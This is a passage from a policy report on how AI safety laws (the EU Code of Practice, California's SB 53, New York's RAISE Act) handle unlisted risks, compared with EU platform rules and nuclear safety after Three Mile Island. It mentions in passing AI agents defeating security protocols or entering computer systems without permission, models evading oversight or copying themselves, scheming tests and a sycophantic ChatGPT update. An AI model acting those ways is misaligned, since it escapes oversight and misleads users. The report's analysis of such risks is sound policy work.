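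A state body with that power could require developers to search for unlisted risks, but these are only proposals. They came from a special review that the Governor ordered, not from SB 53's yearly process. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Newsom cited apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI and agents that worked to defeat security protocols. Both of these reasons for the review resemble dangers already on SB 53's list.

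### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's legislature first passed a tougher version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum. That rule might have encouraged a more thorough search for risks, since a company could break it by overlooking a serious danger. But the search would still have had limits, because RAISE and SB 53 defined the relevant risks similarly, according to California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

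New York has since enacted an amended RAISE Act, and Illinois has passed its own law. Ziosi and colleagues describe both states' frameworks as similar to SB 53 and inspired by it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise groups the three states' laws together as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The amended RAISE Act therefore probably has a closed list too, without a separate duty to search beyond it.

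Congress has not enacted an equivalent of SB 53, and a federal copy would include the same closed list. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement of the California law depends on press coverage, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. These might reveal that a company broke a promise in its framework, but they are much less likely to reveal a risk that no company had to look for.

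## What have developers found beyond the listed risks, and who checks?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of the frameworks they use to comply with the new laws. Both name the Code's four listed risks, and neither adds a fifth systemic risk. They may still have identified others, because signatories send their full frameworks and Model Reports to the AI Office but can publish much less. The public documents do show that the list has changed which risks some companies cover.

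### What the companies publish

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is both its SB 53 framework and the public summary of its EU framework. OpenAI writes that it has "a variety of structured processes" for identifying systemic risks and uses a "holistic" assessment to decide whether a capability could cause severe harm. It draws on its own research and, where appropriate, on academics, independent experts, industry bodies and governments.

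OpenAI says this analysis currently results in the four listed risks. The Code already makes those four compulsory, so the process added nothing to the list. OpenAI does not name any other danger that its experts raised, and its section on identification does not mention fundamental rights, which signatories must consider. Two months later, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) also named no further systemic risk. Its main example of governance in practice was cybersecurity, where OpenAI had been giving European defenders access to its most advanced cyber models.

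Anthropic describes two frameworks on its Transparency Hub. The Frontier Compliance Framework, which is for SB 53 and other legal requirements, covers all four listed risks. The Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, and its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research in fields such as AI development.

Anthropic's voluntary thresholds do not cover cyber offence or manipulation. They do treat automated research as a separate subject, while the Code mentions it only as a possible cause of loss of control. A company that chooses its own list can therefore omit a risk that the regulator considers essential, but it can also give another risk more weight than the regulator does.

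Anthropic also studies discrimination, child safety and election integrity, all of which resemble examples that the Code tells signatories to consider. It does not say on the Hub whether it assessed any of them as a possible systemic risk. It might have rejected discrimination because older models discriminate too, or left the subject to a research team that does not work on EU compliance.

For Google, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, the table uses findings from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed comparison of their frameworks. It examined somewhat older documents from twelve companies and was finished before Anthropic revised its voluntary policy in February 2026. The four companies' newer documents may be better.

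| Developer | Listed risks | Search for other risks | Risks considered and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (May 2026) | Tiers for CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control; no published tiers for manipulation | "Holistic" assessment with outside advice; no other systemic risk named | None named in its section on identification |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Covers all four and uses capability tiers | Threat modelling, red teaming, expert advice and research on emerging risks; studies other subjects but does not call them systemic | None named in its summary |
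| Google (older version) | Covers all four areas | No process for finding new kinds of risk | Little or no explanation |
| Microsoft (older version) | Does not cover all four areas | No process for finding new kinds of risk | Little or no explanation |
| Amazon (older version) | Does not cover all four areas | Suggests that red teaming may reveal new risks, but has no process for finding them | Little or no explanation |
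| xAI (older version) | Does not cover all four areas | Publishes some threat scenarios, but no process for finding new kinds of risk | Little or no explanation |
| Mistral | No published framework | Not published | Not published |

Red teaming, which appears twice in the table, means having testers attack a model or try to provoke bad behaviour.

Some of these gaps exist because a company has not done the work, but in other cases it may have done the work without publishing it. OpenAI currently estimates the probability and severity of harm for three of the listed risks, and it admits that it is "still in the early stages" of working out how to assess manipulation. But it could have recorded the candidate risks it rejected in documents that only the AI Office sees.

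Mistral is harder to judge. It promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish a safety framework, but it was not among the twelve companies with published policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It still had not published one when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) stopped collecting evidence in June. If Mistral has a model with systemic risk, the AI Office should have a copy of its framework, but the Code does not oblige the company to publish the whole document.

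### What happened when the Code listed manipulation

Manipulation is a useful test of what a list can do, because some companies had not been tracking it. Marchetti reports in *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations* that OpenAI dropped manipulation from its voluntary Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The Code, published three months later, required signatories to cover it, and OpenAI included it in its 2026 document.

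The entry has little detail, though. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than tests beforehand. This is reasonable for influence operations. A tester who sees one persuasive message can't know that a thousand fake accounts will post it, but a team watching how people use the model might notice.

The argument is less convincing for a model that gradually misleads a minister or a bank's chief executive in private conversation. The Code covers that case, whereas OpenAI's description focuses on election interference and other coordinated campaigns. Before release, a developer could test how well its model changes people's minds. The Code also requires tiers for every listed risk. OpenAI refers to "this risk tier" in its section on manipulation without defining one, so it may have given the AI Office an unpublished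 tier.

When Anthropic announced its compliance framework in December 2025, it listed cyber offence, CBRN, sabotage and loss of control, but not manipulation. By July 2026, its description of the same framework included manipulation. Anthropic may have added the risk as EU enforcement approached, or it may have left it out of the earlier announcement because that was about SB 53, which does not cover manipulation.

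Google addressed manipulation earlier. Stelling and colleagues found that it was the only one of the twelve companies to cover all four areas, and the Future of Life Institute counts manipulation among the additions to Google's framework. Meta, which refused to sign the Code, had still not published evaluations of manipulation by June 2026, according to the same index. This pattern is weak evidence that the Code pushed signatories to address manipulation, since it involves only a few companies and Google could have had its own reasons.

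Even when a listed risk is long established, a developer can include it in its framework while leaving part of it for later research. OpenAI's higher CBRN tiers concern biological and chemical threats, with nothing specific to nuclear or radiological ones. OpenAI explains that much of the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, and that an attacker would also need fissile material and special equipment. These are good reasons to address biological threats first.

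### One document for two laws

OpenAI uses "systemic risk" to mean both the EU's systemic risks and SB 53's catastrophic risks. Its entry on loss of control combines the Code's wording with SB 53's list of crimes. Readers in California therefore also get an account of manipulation, which SB 53 does not require.

The combination has a disadvantage for the open-ended search. OpenAI defines systemic risk as including risks of severe harm, and its only numerical examples are SB 53's thresholds for deaths and property damage. The word "including" allows for other harms, but a team that starts from these examples will probably think of explosions and epidemics before it thinks of a model that exposes private information about millions of people.

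Anthropic also uses one compliance framework for SB 53 and other laws, while keeping its voluntary policy separate. A shared document could in theory let California enforce a company's promise to look for new risks. OpenAI has given the state little to enforce because it says only that its risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle".

### How outsiders rate the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management. They adapted 65 criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each company on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100%. For risk identification, they considered how well a company classifies known risks, whether it commits to looking for unknown ones, and how it models the ways a risk could lead to harm.

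The median score for identification was 16%, and the highest was OpenAI's 32%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 47%. No company scored above 10% on searching for new kinds of risk, and almost all scored zero. Amazon and G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, suggested that red teaming might turn up new risks. The chipmaker NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks". None of them described a process designed to find risks that nobody had already identified.

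The researchers also scored companies on the reasons they gave for leaving risks out, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10%. OpenAI and Meta do publish tests for including a risk. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing dangers, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Neither company explains which of these tests the excluded risks fail.

The requirement that a risk be measurable is hard to meet in an open-ended search, because researchers rarely have a good test for a danger they have only just noticed. In one of the few explicit rejections, Cohere, a Canadian developer, excluded radiological and nuclear risks and the risk of models acting autonomously or copying themselves, because it considered the research on them immature. Readers can dispute that reason because Cohere stated it. A signatory of the Code with a systemic-risk model could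 not use that reason to drop nuclear weapons or loss of control, which the Code lists, but could try a similar one for an unlisted risk.

In a broader assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a panel of seven experts graded nine companies on six subjects, including safety frameworks. The table shows those grades beside the SaferAI scores for risk identification. The institute did not grade Amazon or Microsoft.

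| Developer | Risk identification score | Safety framework grade |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 32% | C+ |
| Anthropic | 26% | B- |
| Meta | 23% | C- |
| Google | 22% | C |
| xAI | 22% | D |
| Amazon | 11% | Not graded |
| Microsoft | 7% | Not graded |
| Mistral | No framework to score | F |

One of the panel's experts complained of an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and "no discussion of how risks are chosen". The systems safety engineers make a similar criticism. Another expert on the panel pointed out that the largest harms so far include psychosis and suicide among users, as well as cyberattacks. The Code lists public mental health as an example for the open-ended search, so developers have at least one serious candidate to consider.

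Neither rating measures how well companies search for risks in practice. Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies had promised in their frameworks. They note that Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 research paper, but they gave it no credit because a paper is not a standing commitment. A company with a vague framework might also keep good internal records. Conversely, xAI promised to share its evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document for reporting them.

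The scores also depend on judgement. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which it then scored, and it deliberately used an ambitious standard that no AI company was likely to meet. The panel's grades average experts' opinions of a whole framework, so Anthropic's B- is not a grade for finding new risks. Still, the scores for open-ended identification were so low and uniform that a somewhat more lenient scorer would have reached much the same conclusion. The criticism may be less fair to documents that companies later wrote specifically for the Code.

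### What researchers can measure

Developers need a way to test for the risks they identify, and many begin with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how well popular benchmarks match the capabilities and propensities that the Code lists as sources of systemic risk. They collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks and used a language model to match each one to the Code's categories. They checked the model's classifications against human ones for 597 questions.

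On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. The remaining 7.2% concerned other items in the Code's two lists. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own.

These figures cover general-purpose public benchmarks, but developers also have other tests. Prandi and colleagues left out coding tests and a biology test called SecureBio, which both OpenAI and Anthropic had used. The Future of Life Institute's panel credited Anthropic with strong tests of autonomous research and scheming, two subjects closely related to those missing from the six benchmarks.

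The classification is also questionable. Nearly a third of the questions came from BBQ, a benchmark designed to measure social bias, yet bias and all the other categories together made up only that 7.2%. The language model may have classified many questions about stereotypes as tests of accuracy. The finding that no questions were about evading oversight is more reliable, since it doesn't depend on such fine distinctions.

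Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) have since organised their tests around the Code's list. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* describes the Systemic Risk Index, a public website they built that grades AI companies. They sorted 1,188 items from 19 safety benchmarks under the four listed risks and tested 18 models. They reworded each item in several ways and also placed it in a simulated workplace, so that a model could not do well just by having seen the original during training.

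A higher score on the index means safer behaviour. Anthropic's models came first with 73.5 out of 100, and Mistral's came last with 17.9. Manipulation was the lowest of the four scores for seven of the nine companies. The tests themselves may be part of the reason, because a human checker found that rewording an item was most likely to change the harm it tested when the item was about manipulation. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) had also described manipulation tests as at an early stage and cybersecurity tests as fairly mature.

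The index makes the four risks easier for the public to compare, but it has no row for a fifth. Its overall grade for "systemic risk" is the average of the four, so a model could discriminate severely or encourage unhealthy dependence without affecting that grade, unless the behaviour appeared in a test for something else. Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge that some harms may be missing, and they let other researchers add benchmarks. Many visitors may still overlook the limitation. In a survey of 21 users, only 10 said they understood what the scores did not represent.

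Many safety tests exist, so a general lack of them doesn't explain the gap. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations on subjects such as social bias, toxic content and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Emmerson and colleagues started from a much wider catalogue of AI risks, then selected benchmarks for the Code's four. This was a sensible way to help people apply the Code, but it also means that the listed risks will gain better data and more familiar tests, which could make unlisted risks look even less measurable.

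More benchmarks would not replace a search for unlisted risks. Vanschoren warns that fixed tests may miss unforeseen harms and recommends adding red teaming and continuous monitoring.

### What the AI Office has done so far

The Commission was already discussing risks with developers before it could enforce the Act. Reuters' *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (2026) reported in April that the Commission and Anthropic were discussing the company's models, including cyber models not yet available in the EU. A Commission spokesman said that the Code's duty to assess and mitigate risks could apply to a service whether or not the company offered it in Europe. These early talks, however, concerned a risk already on the Code's list.

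Formal checks began on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the letters that the Office sent to providers of general-purpose models. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, so the Office had grounds to ask how they had looked for unlisted risks. It is unclear whether it did. A company could easily answer a question such as "How do you assess systemic risk?" by describing the four listed risks. The Office would learn more by asking which candidate risks the company had rejected.

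The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other developers' models. These channels could be especially useful for unlisted risks. An employee might know that a manager removed a risk from the list before anyone analysed it, and a company that builds a counselling app might see harm that the model's developer never tested for. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that California has no comparable routine for checking frameworks.

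The Scientific Panel of independent experts can also warn the AI Office. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, it can send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. The risk does not have to be one of the Code's four, so the panel could raise a danger that every developer had dismissed, although it would need enough evidence to show that the danger was concrete.

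The European Commission is also working on the quality of tests and of company management. Its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a July 2026 workshop where the AI Office proposed a system for scoring outside evaluators on their skills and independence. Experts from 19 organisations took part and broadly welcomed the proposal, but they asked for clarification on points such as how to judge financial independence.

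The Future of Life Institute's panel found that developers' payments to outside testers limited the testers' independence, and named Google and OpenAI as examples. But a more independent evaluator will not necessarily find more kinds of risk. In METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample document by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, the developer gives evaluators access to its models "for each identified systemic risk". An evaluator limited to those risks can show that the developer tested badly for one of them, such as cyber offence, but would need permission to explore more widely to discover that the developer had overlooked mental health.

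The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how a company should divide responsibility for systemic risk among its staff. It distinguishes overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that the work is sound, and it includes a detailed checklist. This should help ensure that someone is responsible for each known risk. But a company can't assign an owner to a risk it hasn't identified, so a similar guide to open-ended risk identification would be valuable. It could include worked examples of candidate risks that pass or fail the three legal tests.

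Companies can also arrange their own checks. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect members of the company's board, to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. A reviewer could ask why a report leaves out a particular danger. But Anthropic writes these reports under its voluntary policy, so it could change the arrangement without asking a regulator.

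### Proposals to make developers' choices visible

The simplest proposal is for companies to publish the risks they considered and their reasons for accepting or rejecting each one. In the August 2025 version of METR's example framework, a hypothetical developer promises to do this in its model cards. METR also names candidate risks beyond the four, such as concentration of power, economic security and risks to freedom of expression. METR does not present the text as an ideal framework, but the promise is only one sentence long, and a company could adopt it without inventing a new method of risk assessment.

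A developer might object that publishing the list would help attackers or reveal trade secrets. This could justify removing details of a new route to a weapon, but it is hard to see how a company's reasons for rejecting discrimination as a systemic risk would help an attacker. Legal liability is a more serious worry. If a company published its decision to reject a danger and people were later harmed by it, their lawyers would have strong evidence that the company had known about the danger. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments can expose companies to liability, and reply that frameworks are supposed to make companies accountable. They are right about the purpose, but a cautious legal department might discourage staff from writing down awkward candidates at all. Companies might be more candid in a confidential list for the AI Office, but the public would be unable to check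 it.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, proposes a broader solution. She argues that developers make many decisions that look technical but involve values, and that nobody requires them to identify which decisions these are. In one of her examples, OpenAI was testing the capabilities of its GPT-6 Astra model, which sometimes refused to carry out a dangerous task. OpenAI counted each refusal as a successful completion, assuming that the model could have done the task. This was cautious because it risked overestimating the model's abilities rather than missing a dangerous one. Another developer could have counted refusals as failures and reported a lower level of risk.

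Under her proposal, the AI Office would maintain a public taxonomy of the points at which such choices arise, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. Developers would record what they decided at each point and why. The AI Office could compare these decisions and challenge a company whose choices differed from everyone else's, but it would not prescribe what to decide.

Comparing developers' assessments would be particularly useful for unlisted risks. If six developers rejected mental health as a systemic risk because older chatbots caused the same harm, officials could examine that argument once and answer all six. If only one developer had considered the risk, officials could ask the other five why they had not.

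The taxonomy would itself be a fixed list of choices officials already knew about, so a new kind of choice might go unrecorded until someone updated the list. Companies could also fill it in with standard phrases, as many organisations do with compliance forms. Martino Lena doesn't want the AI Office to set fixed standards, so officials might see that a developer's reason was poor but have no agreed rule for rejecting it. They would have to rely on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which can be read in several ways.

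Martino Lena reports that Hungary has suggested putting EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. Such a team might hear about a danger that staff discussed but never wrote down. Lena objects that access is not enough while companies still define what counts as safe or as a conclusive test. The EU would also have to recruit people with scarce skills and persuade mostly American companies to admit them. Inspectors who work beside a company's staff for years may also come to share their assumptions.

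Martino Lena proposes introducing her taxonomy in the next revision of the Code, but the AI Office could try part of the idea sooner. It can already demand documents from providers, and signatories must keep records of their key decisions about risk. Officials could ask every signatory with a systemic-risk model for its latest list of candidate risks, with the reason for each rejection, and compare the replies. A company that could not produce such a list would find it hard to explain how it had searched for risks.

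## How have lists combined with open searches worked in other fields?

The EU combined a list of risks with an open search in its Digital Services Act (DSA), before it had a Code for AI models. The DSA, which regulates online services, requires the largest platforms to look for any systemic risk and names several that they must cover. Nuclear regulators in the United States began with a fixed list of accidents and added a search later, mainly after a 1979 accident that the list had left operators badly prepared to handle.

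### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 34 of the DSA applies to very large platforms and search engines, such as TikTok, Booking.com and Google Search. At least once a year, and before introducing features likely to have a critical impact on the risks, they must identify, analyse and assess "any systemic risks" from the design, functioning or use of their services. Their assessments must include four categories:

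- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, the protection of minors, and physical and mental well-being.

The word "any" makes the duty open-ended, and lawyers and researchers generally read the four categories as a minimum. Hacker and colleagues point out that the DSA doesn't limit systemic risk to the most advanced services or require an impact on the Union market. A platform therefore can't exclude a risk just because older services also pose it, and in this respect the search is wider than the Code's.

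Platforms must publish their assessments and have an independent organisation audit their compliance. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) reproduces the audit provisions, under which an auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". It also records that platforms must keep the documents supporting their assessments for at least three years and give them to regulators on request.

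### Did platforms look beyond the four categories?

Nineteen platforms and search engines published the first reports in November 2024, according to *Systemic Risk Assessments Hold Clues for EU Platform Enforcement* (Sullivan, 2025). *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) described the latest round on 1 December and introduced a searchable library of the documents. Researchers have had less time to study this round than the earlier ones.

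Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, examined the first two rounds of reports from social media platforms, citing documents from seven companies. The companies always started from the four categories, and only Meta added one of its own, "Deceptive and Misleading", for content and behaviour meant to deceive or defraud users. The others only divided the existing categories more finely, for example by separating terrorist content from hate speech.

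The list may already cover even Meta's addition, because fraud is usually illegal and consumer protection is among the fundamental rights that platforms must consider. On a strict count, these companies may have found no risks outside the four categories.

That result is less damning than it sounds, because the categories are so broad that few risks fall outside them. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), on which national regulators sit, reviewed reports from 23 platforms and two search engines in its second annual overview of systemic risks. Under illegal content alone, it lists unsafe toys, money laundering, unlawful holiday lets and the misuse of protected food names. The Code's four specified risks are much narrower, so an AI developer that considered only those would miss far more.

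How well platforms searched within the categories is a better test, and it has drawn more serious criticism. EPD, a network that supports democracy, and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe compared the November 2025 reports with the previous year's and found no meaningful change in how companies described threats to elections and public debate. EPD concluded that companies still mostly blamed outsiders and gave little thought to risks that their own structure created. Watolla quotes X's report, in which the company says that "bad actors may stay a step ahead" of its controls.

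One example is monetisation, in which platforms share revenue with people who post popular material. This can reward those who post harmful material. What To Fix's *De-Risking Social Media Monetisation* rated the third-year reports of seven services, including YouTube, TikTok and Facebook. It found that none of the companies had adequately assessed the risks from these payments, although they had launched or withdrawn several monetisation features during the year. They could have found these risks by examining part of their own business, without having to imagine a new kind of harm.

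Companies also chose their own methods. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) reviewed reports for eight platforms and found that each used a different approach, apart from Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns. Regulators had given them no method to follow. Snapchat rated severity on three levels, Pinterest on four and TikTok on five, while Google used no scale. A reader therefore can't easily tell whether a service that reports higher risks is more dangerous than another or whether its owner is just more candid.

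This freedom has not led to better searches over time. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law studied three rounds of assessments, from 2023 to 2025, and concluded that in their current form they were unlikely to provide meaningful transparency or accountability (EDRi, *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments*, 2026). Campaign groups have reasons to press for more, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute made similar complaints about the first round in a university research brief, *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act*. It found that most companies had paid too little attention to platform design and had not specified their data, metrics and methods, and that the audits had the same faults.

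### What regulators did about weak assessments

The audits don't seem to have corrected this. A comparison of the 2024 to 2025 audits by the consultancy KPMG found that duties on content moderation, such as handling users' complaints, drew the most negative opinions. An auditor can check fairly easily whether a company answers complaints, but it is much harder to say that the company should have thought of another risk.

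KPMG counted 58 formal requests for information that the European Commission had sent under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Risk assessment and mitigation was the most common subject. Fifteen requests led to investigations, and three of those had ended, two with binding commitments and one with a fine.

In November 2026 the European Commission (2026) announced that it had preliminarily found TikTok in breach of the DSA, a finding TikTok can still contest. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reported that month on the Commission's objections to the app's main feed. The concern fits a named category, since the DSA expressly mentions minors and mental well-being. The case is therefore evidence that a regulator can enforce a broad list, but it provides little evidence about whether a regulator can punish a company for missing an unlisted risk.

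The Board has added a modest search of its own. If several independent experts have corroborated a risk, the Board considers it even if platforms did not report it. But it still arranges its overview in the order of Article 34 and doesn't judge whether any company has complied. Watolla criticised the overview's first edition, from 2025, for not showing which companies or groups reported particular risks, which makes it hard to see what the platforms missed.

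### How similar are platforms and AI developers?

Under both the DSA and the Code, a company searches for risks in its own product, has a commercial interest in what it finds, chooses its own method and reports to the Commission. The DSA evidence therefore gives reason to expect that signatories of the Code will describe the listed risks at length, emphasise malicious users and say little about their own business decisions.

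Outsiders can check platforms more easily than AI models, however. Anyone can open TikTok and see what it recommends, and journalists and charities had documented many harms before the DSA existed. Conversations with an AI model are mostly private, and the worst harms on the Code's list have not happened. The DSA also requires audits and published assessments, and gives researchers a legal route to obtain platforms' data. Under the Code, much of the equivalent material goes only to the AI Office. If platforms searched poorly for risks under that much scrutiny, AI developers may well search even less thoroughly under the Code.

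One difference in the Code's favour is that most of the sources of risk it lists concern the model itself. A signatory that works through the list carefully will find it harder to blame everything on bad actors.

The two regimes have also begun to overlap. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine in August 2026 (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). The designation subjects OpenAI to a law that names mental well-being and the protection of minors, neither of which is among the Code's four risks. But Hacker and colleagues point to Recital 118 of the AI Act, which concerns models built into designated services. It presumes that a company meets its AI Act duties through its DSA assessment, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. A company might use this presumption to do one search for risks instead of two.

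### Design-basis accidents and WASH-1400

Early nuclear engineers could not calculate how likely a serious accident was, so they designed each plant to withstand a list of "credible" events, known as design-basis accidents. These included the rupture of a large cooling pipe and the loss of outside power. Designers could ignore a meteor strike because it was possible but not considered credible. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that engineers used experience, not formal risk calculations, to judge which events were credible.

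The alternative was probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts ask what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. They trace chains of failures and combine the probabilities of the individual steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reactor's relief valve opens three times a year, sticks open once in every 100 openings, and operators respond wrongly to one stuck valve in ten. The expected frequency of the sequence is 3 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.003 a year. A country with 70 such reactors would expect this sequence about once every five years.

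It took more than 20 years to develop a workable way to estimate the chance of a catastrophe at a whole nuclear plant. General Electric proposed the idea in 1953 but struggled to identify all the ways a plant could fail. In the 1960s, a contractor calculated the chance of a catastrophe as between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion a year. Officials recognised that these figures were impossibly optimistic, largely because it is hard to estimate failures with a common cause. For example, a backup pump may fail along with the main one if the same mechanic has maintained both wrongly. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by multiplying the failure rates of two safety filters that tend to miss the same things.

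The first full-scale assessment was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, known as WASH-1400. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, started it in 1972. More than 50 staff and contractors, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, worked on it for three years and studied two reactors in detail.

Their results showed that large pipe breaks, the central concern of existing safety rules, contributed less to the danger than engineers had thought. Small leaks, human errors and brief disturbances in a plant's operation mattered more. Small leaks were much more likely than large breaks and could lead to the same damage.

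In 1978, a panel of seven experts led by the physicist Hal Lewis reported that the study had understated the uncertainties and dealt poorly with fires, earthquakes and human error, but praised how it had mapped accident sequences. In January 1979 the NRC, which had taken over regulation, withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. Newspapers reported that the study was unreliable. The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later.

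### What happened at Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, pumps supplying water to the steam generators at a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stopped. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system and a relief valve opened as designed, but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. Cooling water escaped through the open valve for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

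Emergency pumps came on automatically and would have prevented serious damage at full flow. But steam forming in the reactor pushed water into the tank where the operators measured the water level, so the level rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators had been trained to avoid overfilling the system, so they cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was left uncovered, and part of it melted. The building contained most of the radiation, and the main effect on public health was severe but short-lived mental distress.

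The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that "a preoccupation developed" with large-break accidents. Regulators and companies had assumed that if a plant could survive those, they didn't need to worry about smaller ones. The table shows why that assumption failed.

| | Large pipe break | Small leak |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Automatic equipment must act very quickly | Operators may have time to help or make things worse |
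| Pressure in the reactor | Drops, so low-pressure pumps can add water | Can stay high, so high-pressure pumps must add water |
| Hydrogen in the containment building | Not expected to be significant for weeks | Enough to burn or explode within 10 hours at Three Mile Island |

The list also shaped operator training and equipment checks. Licence applicants had to analyse only single failures, so training did not prepare operators for two independent failures at once. The training simulator could not reproduce the conditions they faced that morning. The relief valve did not count as "safety-related" equipment, which exempted it from the strictest checks. The President's Commission observed that people in the industry had come to treat meeting the regulations as the same thing as being safe.

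Better information was available. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with the same manufacturer's reactors. In one of those cases, in 1977, operators had also interfered with the emergency cooling, but the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and was not seriously damaged. Thirteen months before the accident, one of the manufacturer's engineers urged the company to give operators clearer instructions, but it sent none. The NRC had not used WASH-1400 systematically either. The President's Commission calculated from the study's estimates that the industry should have expected such an accident within the 400 reactor-years it had already accumulated.

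WASH-1400 did not predict the Three Mile Island accident exactly. It studied a different manufacturer's reactor design, and its accident sequences did not include a misleading instrument causing operators to turn off pumps they needed. But it correctly identified the kind of accident that deserved more attention, even though outside experts rightly distrusted its probability estimates. A search for AI risks could likewise be useful without producing reliable probabilities.

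### How nuclear regulators combine the two methods

After the accident, the NRC kept its list and used the open search more. In a 1995 policy, it called for wider use of probabilistic assessment in a way that "complements the NRC's deterministic approach", meaning the older rules built around a fixed list of accidents. Bartel wrote in 2016 that plants must still meet those rules. Companies and the regulator use risk assessments to find weaknesses, decide where to spend money and evaluate proposed changes to a plant.

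Findings from the search can also lead to new fixed requirements. WASH-1400 identified the total loss of a plant's alternating-current power as an important danger, and the NRC adopted a rule on it in 1988, 13 years after the study. Even a successful search may therefore change the rules slowly. Later analysts widened the search to include fires, floods, earthquakes and plants running below full power.

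The NRC has written guidance on whether a risk assessment is technically good enough to support a decision, but the Code has no equivalent for open-ended identification. However, a signatory must act on the systemic risks it identifies, whereas the nuclear industry in the 1970s did not have to use WASH-1400's findings. This duty is an improvement, but it also gives a developer a reason not to find risks. WASH-1400's analysts did not have that reason because they had no plants of their own to repair.

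### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A nuclear plant has a known set of pumps, valves and pipes and is used for one purpose, so analysts can diagram most of the ways it might fail. People use a general-purpose AI model for thousands of purposes, often in software its developer has never seen, and a newer model may replace it within months. Even in the nuclear industry, results for one manufacturer's reactor did not transfer fully to another's.

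Regulators also have more power over nuclear plants. A company needs a licence to operate one, and inspectors can visit the plant, whereas no AI developer needs a licence from the AI Office to release a model. But access alone would not be enough. The President's Commission found that the NRC relied heavily on companies' own records and had no systematic way to look for patterns in the reports it received. The AI Office could repeat that mistake if it filed incident reports from different developers without comparing them.

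Nuclear analysts could draw on decades of experience with valves, pumps and entire reactors. AI developers have no such record for their newest models, but they can partly make up for this by running a model thousands of times in a day and studying its mistakes without endangering anyone, which no reactor owner could do. These tests reveal less about how people will behave when they rely on the model, which matters because human failures can make an accident worse. The President's Commission concluded that Three Mile Island would have been a minor incident without them.

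## What would each approach have found in three real cases?

AI developers have no accident record like the nuclear industry's, but they have published enough about three recent cases to compare the approaches. Anthropic restricted a model in 2026 because it was unusually good at hacking. The same year, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic entered real computer systems without permission. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too agreeable.

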